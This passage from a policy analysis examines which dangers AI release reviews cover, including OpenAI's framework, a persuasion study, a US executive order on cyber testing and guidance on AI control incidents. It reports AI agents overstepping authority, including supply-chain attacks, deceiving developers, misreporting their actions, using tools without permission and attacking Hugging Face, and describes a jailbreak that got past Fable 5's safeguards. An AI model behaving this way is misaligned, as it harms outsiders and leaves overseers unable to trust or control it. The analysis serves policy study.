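But OpenAI's criteria are pass-or-fail, while in the formula a high value for one term can make up for a low value for another. The formula would put the example's $10 billion danger on the list, because testing for it returns $12 for every dollar spent, but the danger would fail OpenAI's severity criterion, which starts at hundreds of billions. OpenAI argues that a high bar keeps attention on the worst outcomes, and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser ones. That is reasonable if those other parts examine the danger before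 release.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the test wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and each false alarm causes a release delay that costs $50 million. That adds about $4.9 million to the expected cost, nearly doubling it. At p = 2% the test is still clearly worthwhile, but a less accurate test of a less likely danger might not be.

Finally, p changes from one model to the next. The Code calls for developers to extrapolate from current trends when they look for systemic risks, so a reviewer following it could not permanently drop a category because today's model is harmless. When p is very low, a sensible compromise is to skip the expensive test and run a cheap one that would show if p has risen.

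### Does a danger need a test before it gets a category?

The problem with OpenAI's measurability criterion is that if a danger needs a test to get on the list, and developers mainly pay for tests of dangers already on it, a danger without a test may never get one. This could easily happen to dangers from AI systems working together, since researchers have found few benchmark questions about them. A missing test is a reason to develop one, just as a building inspector with no instrument for detecting gas leaks would get one rather than leave gas leaks out of the inspection.

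There is a good argument for leaving a danger off the list until a decent test for it exists. A release review has to end in a decision, and a category without a test gives the decision-makers no basis for one. They might approve every model because nothing was found, or hold one back because somebody had a bad feeling about it. A published list that includes an untested danger can also mislead the public, who will reasonably assume that somebody checked. On this view, the honest course is to put the danger on a research list in the meantime, as OpenAI does.

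In the formula, the reply means setting d to zero, which makes the benefit of testing zero too. This is correct if no test exists, but d does not have to be high. With the other numbers as they were at p = 2%, a test needs to catch only about one dangerous model in 24 to be worth $5 million. A few experts trying to provoke the behaviour for two weeks could plausibly do better. OpenAI asks for tests that "closely track" the potential for harm, which is a much higher standard, and it sets no deadline for a Research Category to have one.

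The Code's approach to this is better, at least for most dangers. Its seventh recital invokes the precautionary principle for risks that the data do not yet allow developers to assess fully. Developers identify the risk first and work out how to judge it afterwards. They must also include open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour instead of scoring the model on fixed questions. For the four named risks, however, the Code requires measurable tiers, including for manipulation, where they are hardest to write.

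OpenAI is also less strict in practice than its criteria suggest. The table of contents of its system card for Astra lists tests for unintended communication between agents, outside the chapter on the Preparedness Framework. So a danger can fail the measurability criterion and still get some testing, though without a threshold that has a stated consequence.

It seems best for reviewers to choose how they examine a danger based on how well it can be measured, but not to skip one because it is hard to measure. A danger with a good test can have a numerical threshold, while one with a poor test can still get a fixed amount of expert time, a written judgment, and a plain statement of how little the result proves.

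### Persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a category for persuasion from 2023 until April 2025. The updated framework says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but doesn't say which criteria they fail, though it mentions severity and argues that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, says the company deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. Later in 2025, the European Commission's final Code named harmful manipulation as a risk that every signatory must assess, and Google DeepMind introduced a capability level for it.

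It is now hard to argue that persuasion can't be measured. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. Several of the researchers work at UK AISI. The team registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

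In the first experiment, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. Each then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with either an AI model or a human trying to persuade them, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. To give the humans a fair chance, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people to find the most persuasive, and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

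In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. A third experiment used professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in attitude compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
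|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No individual human did better than the AI average by more than chance would explain. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

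The AI's main advantage seems to be quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far attitudes moved, whether or not the claims were true. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate.

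The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person and the AI raised about 21p more.

These results make a strong case for a persuasion category. The AI beat skilled people who had money at stake, and it can cheaply hold thousands of conversations at once, which no team of canvassers could have done in 2021. The harm could also be permanent. A government can't rerun an election just because voters later change their minds. A campaign against vaccination during an epidemic could kill thousands of people, which would meet even OpenAI's definition of severe.

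The best case against including the category rests partly on the same study. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the attitude experiments. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. If a campaign held such conversations with one voter in 20, the electorate's average attitude would shift by about 0.65 points at first and 0.1 points months later. These figures measure changes in attitudes, not votes, and the participants were paid to complete the conversation, while real voters could leave. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

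Using persuasion as a release test has another problem. The experiments included models as old as GPT-4o, and all the models tested were already in use. A threshold of "more persuasive than human experts" would catch nearly every new frontier model. Holding back any one of them would avert little harm (*a* in the formula would be close to zero), because a campaigner could use another.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as harm, which no experiment can settle. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers deaths, injuries and economic damage. A model that helped to swing an election would not directly cause any of these, so persuasion could fail the criterion however strong the evidence became. The Commission includes democratic processes among the things at risk, so by its definition, swinging an election is itself a harm.

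The durability results suggest that the danger is greatest when a persuader can choose the moment, such as the week before a vote, or can return to the same person repeatedly. Reviewers could therefore check how readily a model will run political conversations under a false identity, and whether the developer's monitoring would catch someone running thousands of them. They could also check whether a new model is much more persuasive than those already available. Counting factual claims per conversation might be an easy way to decide when a full experiment is needed, but a developer could game such a simple measure, and it would miss a model that persuaded people by other means.

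### Loss of control and automated AI research

When OpenAI split its "model autonomy" category in 2025, it kept only self-improvement as a Tracked Category. It reasoned that a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities was plausible, new and perhaps impossible to remedy, and that self-improvement needed different tests from the other kinds of autonomy. A model reaches the High level if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be that progress that took five months in 2024 takes about four weeks, and that this pace lasts for several months.

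The objection to making automated research a category is that faster research is not itself a harm. It could also produce better medicines or safety techniques, and any deaths would come from what the research produced, which other categories already cover. The Code takes roughly this view by treating automated research as a source of risk. The best answer is that if a developer makes two years of progress in five months, the people writing tests and safeguards for the other categories may not keep up. That would make every other part of the review less reliable, and a reviewer who waited for harm in one of those categories would notice too late.

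A release review is also not well suited to testing for this danger, because a developer can use a model to speed up its own research without ever releasing it. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by requiring the company, at the Critical level, to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whether or not it plans a release.

For loss of control more broadly, OpenAI argued in 2025 that the threat models were not mature enough. That is a fair description of scenarios in which an AI system copies itself across the internet and kills thousands of people. Each step is conceivable, but nobody can say how likely the whole sequence is. Tests are also hard to interpret, since a model that recognises a simulation may behave well for that reason, or behave badly because it sees no harm in doing so there. Even with a good measurement of propensity, reviewers would not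 know how much overstepping is too much.

The case for a full category has become stronger since then, as models have begun to overstep in practice, including in the compromise of Hugging Face in July 2026. Tests can also distinguish between models. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported that UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated security work in which some targets were off limits. Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none, though in a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes invented people to deceive developers, and sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway.

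UK AISI had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards for these tests, and it cautioned that Astra might have known the situation was simulated. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative, but some of the rise may be due to better hacking skills, since a more skilled model will complete more of the attacks it starts.

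On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it told users about its work. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose its actions accurately. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that it also used outside tools and services without asking.

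The problems OpenAI cited for stopping the release were not in any Tracked Category. They concerned propensity, which OpenAI had covered in a separate alignment chapter when it reviewed GPT-6 Astra. If reviewers had examined only the 2025 framework's Tracked Categories, they could have found the hacking and biology safeguards adequate and had no stated ground for stopping the release. The decision is good evidence that tests of propensity can already support a decision not to release, which critics of the category doubted.

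It is weaker evidence that the tests are good. Jain's statement gave no score or threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or why its predecessor was acceptable despite the behaviour UK AISI saw. OpenAI could lower the threshold for the next model without outsiders knowing. A category with a published threshold would make that harder.

Such a threshold would have to allow for a trade-off that Jain described. A model that stops at every obstacle will stay within its authority, but it will also be lazy and leave work unfinished. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A test that counted only oversteps would reward a model for giving up, so reviewers also need to measure how much work the model completes.

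Engadget reported that OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and train the same base model further, with rewards for the right behaviour. If that works, the delay will have set OpenAI back relatively little. But the retraining could also make later reviews less reliable. Training a model on the behaviour a test looks for can teach it merely to pass the test, so reviewers of the next version would need new scenarios.

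OpenAI has since moved alignment testing to an earlier stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists the testing under internal deployment, before public release. Early testing makes more sense for this category than for any other, because a model can overstep its limits on the developer's own computers, as the models that attacked Hugging Face did.

### Rights and everyday harms

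Release reviews have moved away from discrimination, invasion of privacy and harm to individual users, which are the dangers that people are most likely to have met already. The first two drafts of the EU Code listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that some passages might be unchanged only because the drafters had not got to them yet. The third draft, in March 2025, did change the treatment of discrimination, moving it to a list of further risks for developers to consider.

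Much depends on that classification. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had two commitments for every provider of general-purpose models and 16 more only for providers of models with systemic risk. The final Code keeps fundamental rights as one of its five types of risk and lists "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk. A developer has to consider discrimination when it compiles its list, but doesn't have to analyse it further if it concludes that the risk is not systemic.

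Britain made a similar change more openly. When Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, gave the AI Security Institute its present name in February 2025, the government said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still studies some social harms, including persuasion, so the new name did not restrict it to narrowly defined national security.

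The best argument for leaving these dangers out is that a release review is poorly suited to catching them. Whether a model discriminates depends heavily on how an employer or a bank uses it, which testers cannot know in advance. Someone who is unfairly refused a job can complain or sue under existing law, and a court can order a remedy, but no court can undo an epidemic. Most of these harms can also occur without a frontier model. A small team of virologists and hackers would have little to add on employment law, and would do most of its reviewing badly if it had to cover every danger.

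This argument is weaker for models that many businesses share. When ten thousand employers each write their own flawed hiring test, an applicant who fails one can try another, but if they all use the same model, the applicant may fail everywhere and never find out why. The Code's contributing characteristics include risks that grow with a model's reach, and this is one of them. Lawsuits are also slow, and people can sue only if they know they have been harmed.

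These dangers fare better under the cost-benefit formula than under either set of criteria. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model has a serious bias against some group of job applicants. A test catches it 80% of the time, the developer's correction prevents half of the harm, and the harm is valued at $100 million. Testing is then worth $20 million. Bias tests are mostly automated, so testing might cost $1 million, a return of 20 to one, compared with 12 to one for the $10 billion danger. These numbers are invented, and putting a dollar value on an infringement of someone's rights is contentious. But they show how a common, modest harm with a cheap test can deserve a place in a review even though it would never count as a catastrophe.

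The same people need not test for every hazard on the list. A government could have its equality regulator test for discrimination and a security institute test for weapons risks. This fails if each body assumes the other is doing the work. When a government removes bias from a reviewer's remit, as Britain did, it should say which body will test models for bias before release, or admit that none will.

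## What happened when the United States wrote a review for cyber capabilities alone?

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary government review of how well new AI models can hack. The order contains no test for any other hazard. Officials wrote it within about two months of one alarming model, and they soon faced problems that a test of hacking ability would not have revealed.

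### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave access to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences first.

The government took this seriously. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the then chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called an urgent meeting with financial executives. Federal agencies rushed to get access to Mythos. OpenAI soon previewed a model with similar abilities, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to its own select group. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested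 licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

The order that the White House planned to sign on May 21 was much milder. Under that draft, developers could choose whether to share a model with the government, which would have it for up to 90 days. The White House had arranged a signing ceremony with technology executives but called it off at the last minute. In *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Council on Foreign Relations fellows Ferren and Nguyen attribute the reversal to concern that a 90-day window would make American companies less competitive with Chinese ones.

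The signed order cut the period to 30 days, although some in industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. The other notable change BGR found was that the final version required the departments designing the review to also consult the secretary of commerce. The May draft had left out the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Neither change affected which dangers the government would test for.

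### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, sets out the review. It begins by giving the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process "to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in codes and electronic spying, and Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The departments also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no number or public definition.

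The text then gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with CISA, the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant and others in the Department of War. This wording is ambiguous. The literal reading is that the director decides where the threshold lies, since the previous sentence mentions no other determination. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, think the director decides which models have crossed the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, thinks the director does both. The Commerce Department must be consulted about the benchmark but is not listed among those consulted about the determination.

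Developers can then take three voluntary steps. They can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order's 30-day period of government access comes before a developer releases a model to selected users, although news reports often described it as coming before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on September 1 and to everyone on December 1, the government's access would begin on August 2 at the earliest, and the three months between the two releases would not count towards the 30 days. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that offered access for one afternoon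 would still be within the order's terms.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The order also does not require a developer to fix problems the government finds. If the NSA concluded that a model could shut down a power grid, section 3 would not authorise the agency to delay the model's release.

Cyber capability is therefore both the trigger for the review and its scope. A model becomes "covered" only through its cyber score, and the cyber assessment is the only test section 3 requires. Officials could presumably use their 30 days with a covered model to test it on nerve agents as well, if the developer's conditions allowed that. But they don't have to, and they would never get the chance with a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking.

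Even within cyber, the benchmark covers only capability. Section 3 does not mention testing a model's safeguards or its propensity to attack systems without being told to, and both omissions mattered within weeks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking and questions on sensitive biology, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. The government's framework was not due until August 1.

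Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which cited national security powers, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off the models for everyone. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, described this as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

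*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the trouble was a jailbreak: researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

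Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and said it stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, which Lutnick confirmed on X, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

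Most of what outsiders know about this episode comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. If the company is right, the suspension prevented little harm, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. But officials who have just heard that a powerful model's safeguards failed cannot know this until someone compares the model with others. Reviewers could have made that comparison before release.

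The review in Executive Order 14409 would not have helped much, even if it had been running by then. A cyber benchmark would have shown that the underlying model was extremely good at hacking, which Anthropic had already announced. Officials needed to know how well the safeguards worked and how much a jailbroken Fable 5 would add to the tools attackers already had.

The suspension also showed that section 3(c) gives developers little protection, because it stops officials from using section 3 to create a licensing requirement but not from using other laws to take a model off the market. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary review would have to consider these other powers. It might take part to stay on good terms with the government, or it might worry that what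 it revealed would lead to another letter.

Anthropic responded with promises that went further than the order. It said it would give the government early access to models that advanced capabilities in any area relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also proposed that developers and governments score jailbreaks by the same four criteria, which were how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. The Amazon jailbreak would have scored very low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparisons were sound.

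### An unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the metrics were also secret. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, officials invited industry partners to a meeting about it the next day.

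The White House told Semafor that it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. Semafor also cited a Politico report that the review would cover only the most advanced models from American developers and would exempt cheaper ones. This exemption would save work, but it assumes that weaker models are not dangerous. Ferren points out that researchers have reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about vulnerabilities with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

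The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published its test questions, developers could train models to answer them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worried the NSA. Semafor's columnist added that the government might want to conceal how a new model could help the government's own hackers. But these reasons don't apply to a list of the hazards under review, or to a statement of what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Without those, outsiders can't tell whether the finished framework covers anything beyond the order's cyber tests.

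The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose that a review took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive", but the public does not know what the government found. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

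On the same day, Anthropic reported that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. The attempts may not have been serious, but the government's new review did not have to examine the risk of biological weapons.

### The case for testing only hacking

The order's narrowness has some sensible defenders. *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* collects reactions from deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues for the Atlantic Council, another think tank. Bansal thought the administration was right to concentrate on cyber, where the risks are more immediate and bear directly on national security. This was hard to dispute in June 2026, because Mythos already existed and other developers were catching up.

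Hacking is also easier to measure than most hazards. Testers can let a model carry out an entire attack on an isolated copy of a real system and see whether it gets in. Nobody can responsibly let a beginner finish making a biological weapon, so biology reviewers must rely on substitutes such as written questions about laboratory work. A government with 60 days to develop its first benchmark could reasonably start with cyber.

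Early access also helps more in cyber than in other fields. Ferren describes the order as an attempt to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers reach them. A bank can often patch its software within 30 days, but a hospital that learns a model can help design a virus cannot vaccinate its patients in that time. Adding the word "biological" to section 3 would not be enough, because the trusted-partner scheme would do much less against an epidemic.

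Ferren himself doubts that the window will achieve much. Finding flaws is often the easy part, he writes, and many school districts and water plants struggle to install the patches they already have. The federal government has also cut its cybersecurity workforce.

The remaining argument for reviewing only cyber capabilities is that evaluators are scarce. Nguyen warns that defining covered models too narrowly will leave dangerous capabilities unexamined, while defining them too broadly will exhaust the few people able to do the reviews. The shortage is a real constraint, particularly for classified work. But Nguyen still wants the definition to include systems at the forefront of autonomous operations and scientific reasoning as well as cyber, with a review only when a system raises new or unresolved problems.

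Examining fewer systems for more dangers is a better way to save evaluators' time. Leaving biology out frees few people for cyber, because an expert in software vulnerabilities could not do much of a biology review anyway. The government would save money by sharing secure facilities, computing power and help from the developer's engineers between the two reviews, but it would still need to hire biologists.

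By June, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all had agreements with CAISI for national-security testing before release, CSIS noted. Defenders of the order could also argue, then, that it left other hazards to CAISI while the NSA dealt with hacking. But CAISI's work already included cyber, and deBlanc-Knowles worried that a separate process would leave companies unsure which agency to work with on what.

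### What the critics wanted to change

Theo Bearman, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), made the most direct criticism of the order's scope. Bearman argued that when the government decides which models are covered, it should also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and a model's ability to speed up AI research. This would change which models are reviewed as well as what the reviews cover, so a model with dangerous biology skills would be reviewed even if it were poor at hacking.

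O'Brien, also at IAPS, wanted the benchmark to cover models that companies keep for their own use. Developers usually run their strongest models internally first, and may never release some of them. The order lets a developer submit a model "under development", but the access period is counted back from the date of a planned release to partners, and a model that stays inside the company has no such date. This gap matters most for automated AI research, which a company can do with a model it never releases.

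The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for members of Congress, identified three ways the review could miss dangerous models. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problems. A longer list of hazards would help only with the second. The briefing also noted that the order provides no new money and leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work.

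The 30-day window may be a bigger problem than it looks. IAPS noted that outside evaluators have already had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the short periods that developers allow them, and the government would also use the 30 days to prepare its own defences. If officials added three more hazards without extending the window, they might review all four superficially rather than review cyber capabilities adequately.

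In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. If the threshold is too high, the director's results will never show the models it misses as failures. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while government agencies still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money, though an extra assessor would add time and cost.

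Liu's objection would apply however many hazards a review covered, and it would become stronger if the government simply added hazards to the NSA's job. The agency knows a great deal about breaking into computers, so outsiders have some reason to trust its judgment on hacking, but much less reason to trust it on biological viruses.

### Hugging Face and the September accord

In July 2026, before the framework was finished, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face.

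The order missed an important part of the one hazard it was meant to cover. Its benchmark measures only cyber capability, but this hacking incident also depended on the agents' propensity to overstep. A review shortly before release would also have come too late, because the harm happened during testing.

Other companies had similar trouble. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half affected someone outside the company. The article's author, an executive at the security firm Mitiga, puts the true number above 80. That is a personal tally by someone whose company sells security services, but the disclosed cases alone show that the Hugging Face incident was not isolated.

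The White House responded in September with another voluntary measure, an accord signed by Trump and the leaders of six technology companies. Under it, the companies would strengthen internal controls, use outside auditors and set up board committees. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that Trump called for "tremendous self-policing" but that his administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. The accord could do some good, because an auditor working inside a company might notice misbehaving agents well before a release review began. But it did not broaden the government's cyber review, which the FAS was still describing as an assessment of cyber capabilities ten days later.

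### The October guidance on control incidents

On October 16 the government did address agents that exceed their instructions, when NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order requires officials to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

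Its main contribution is to define an "SI control incident". According to the National Law Review, this occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on a task, or the operator's means of human oversight. The AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The two can overlap, as when an agent breaks into another company's network, but the document also gives examples that involve no hacking, such as an agent moving physical machinery without permission, contacting outsiders or making unauthorised payments.

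The practices are mostly sensible precautions. Companies should assess the risks before they start a training run or test, and expect agents to find and exploit any mistakes in the controls. They should be able to shut an agent down quickly, and should check that their containment works before they restart it. After an incident, they should tell the people affected and make any reports the law requires. They can also voluntarily share further details with the NSA and the renamed CAISSI.

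The definition excludes attacks in which someone tricks an agent with hidden instructions, on the grounds that the agent was then following orders. This distinction helps reviewers separate a model's own propensities from its vulnerability to manipulation, but it makes little difference to the victim. A TechRadar article criticizes the guidance for being written for AI companies, even though none of the outsiders harmed in the disclosed cases was training or testing an agent at the time.

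Four months after Trump gave the NSA and CISA a review limited to hacking ability, the two agencies treated loss of control as a danger in its own right. But their guidance deals with accidents during training and testing. It sets no threshold for release and gives no reviewer a right to examine a model. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may add a section on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions to its main incident guide. This would help companies respond to more kinds of harm, but it would not establish whether the next model is safe to release.

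### CAISSI in November

If the NSA tests only for hacking, CAISI is the obvious place for the government to test for everything else. By November 2026, the centre was in poor shape to do so. The Associated Press reported that the centre's director had been hired and fired within days in April, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been running it as well. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

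Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politicians alter or bury findings that the AI industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. Since the centre no longer publishes its reports, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether anyone had changed them.

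This weakens the argument that the order could safely leave biology and loss of control to someone else. CAISSI is still active, as its part in the DualChem chemistry benchmark and the October guidance shows, but no law requires it to test a particular model for biological risks before release. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, thought the administration's habit of treating AI safety as a matter for national security officials also pushed aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Neither the NSA's benchmark nor CAISSI's core work covers those areas.

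The president's order expressly does not make testing compulsory, but Congress could require some testing through either of two proposals that the Congressional Research Service pointed to in July. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill, would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft, would set out transparency rules, assessments and security testing for frontier models.

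## What is gained and lost when a review checks only some dangers?

The most obvious drawback of a narrow review is that nobody looks for the dangers left off its list. A narrow scope can also exempt some models from review, or make people too confident in the ones that pass. But narrow reviews also have advantages, and a long list of dangers is of little use if reviewers examine all of them badly.

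### Models that never reach review

Suppose developers release 100 models in a year. Ten pass a threshold for dangerous cyber capability, and ten pass one for dangerous biological capability. If a government reviews only the models that pass the cyber threshold, as the United States does under Executive Order 14409, the number of dangerous biology models it misses depends on how much the two groups overlap. If eight of the ten biology models also pass the cyber threshold, the government misses two. If the two capabilities are unrelated, only about one of the ten will pass, and the government misses about nine.

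Even in the better case, where an overlap of eight means a correlation of 0.78 between passing one threshold and passing the other, a fifth of the dangerous biology models escape review. Adding a biological trigger would close the gap. The government would then review 12 models instead of 10 if the overlap is eight, or about 19 if the skills are unrelated, but every extra review would be of a model with dangerous biology skills. The government would also need a biology test cheap enough to run on all 100 models.

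The overlap between hacking and biology skills is uncertain, though the two seem related. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* compares the cyber and biological capabilities of frontier models and concludes that biology is following the same path as hacking, some way behind. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score. The benchmarks cover skills such as troubleshooting laboratory experiments and writing code to run laboratory machines. SecureBio calculates the index by the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, and tests every model with identical settings so that the scores are comparable. The scores have clearly risen from one generation of models to the next.

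If biology does lag behind hacking, a cyber trigger would work fairly well for general-purpose models, because a model would usually pass the cyber threshold before it became dangerous in biology. But any two abilities that improve every year will look closely related over time, as a child's height and vocabulary do. The trigger's reliability depends on whether, among models released in the same few months, the best at biology are also the best at hacking.

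Some newer models score lower on SecureBio's index than older ones in the same family because they refuse risky questions. A trigger based on these scores could miss a model that still has all its dangerous knowledge, which someone could extract with a jailbreak.

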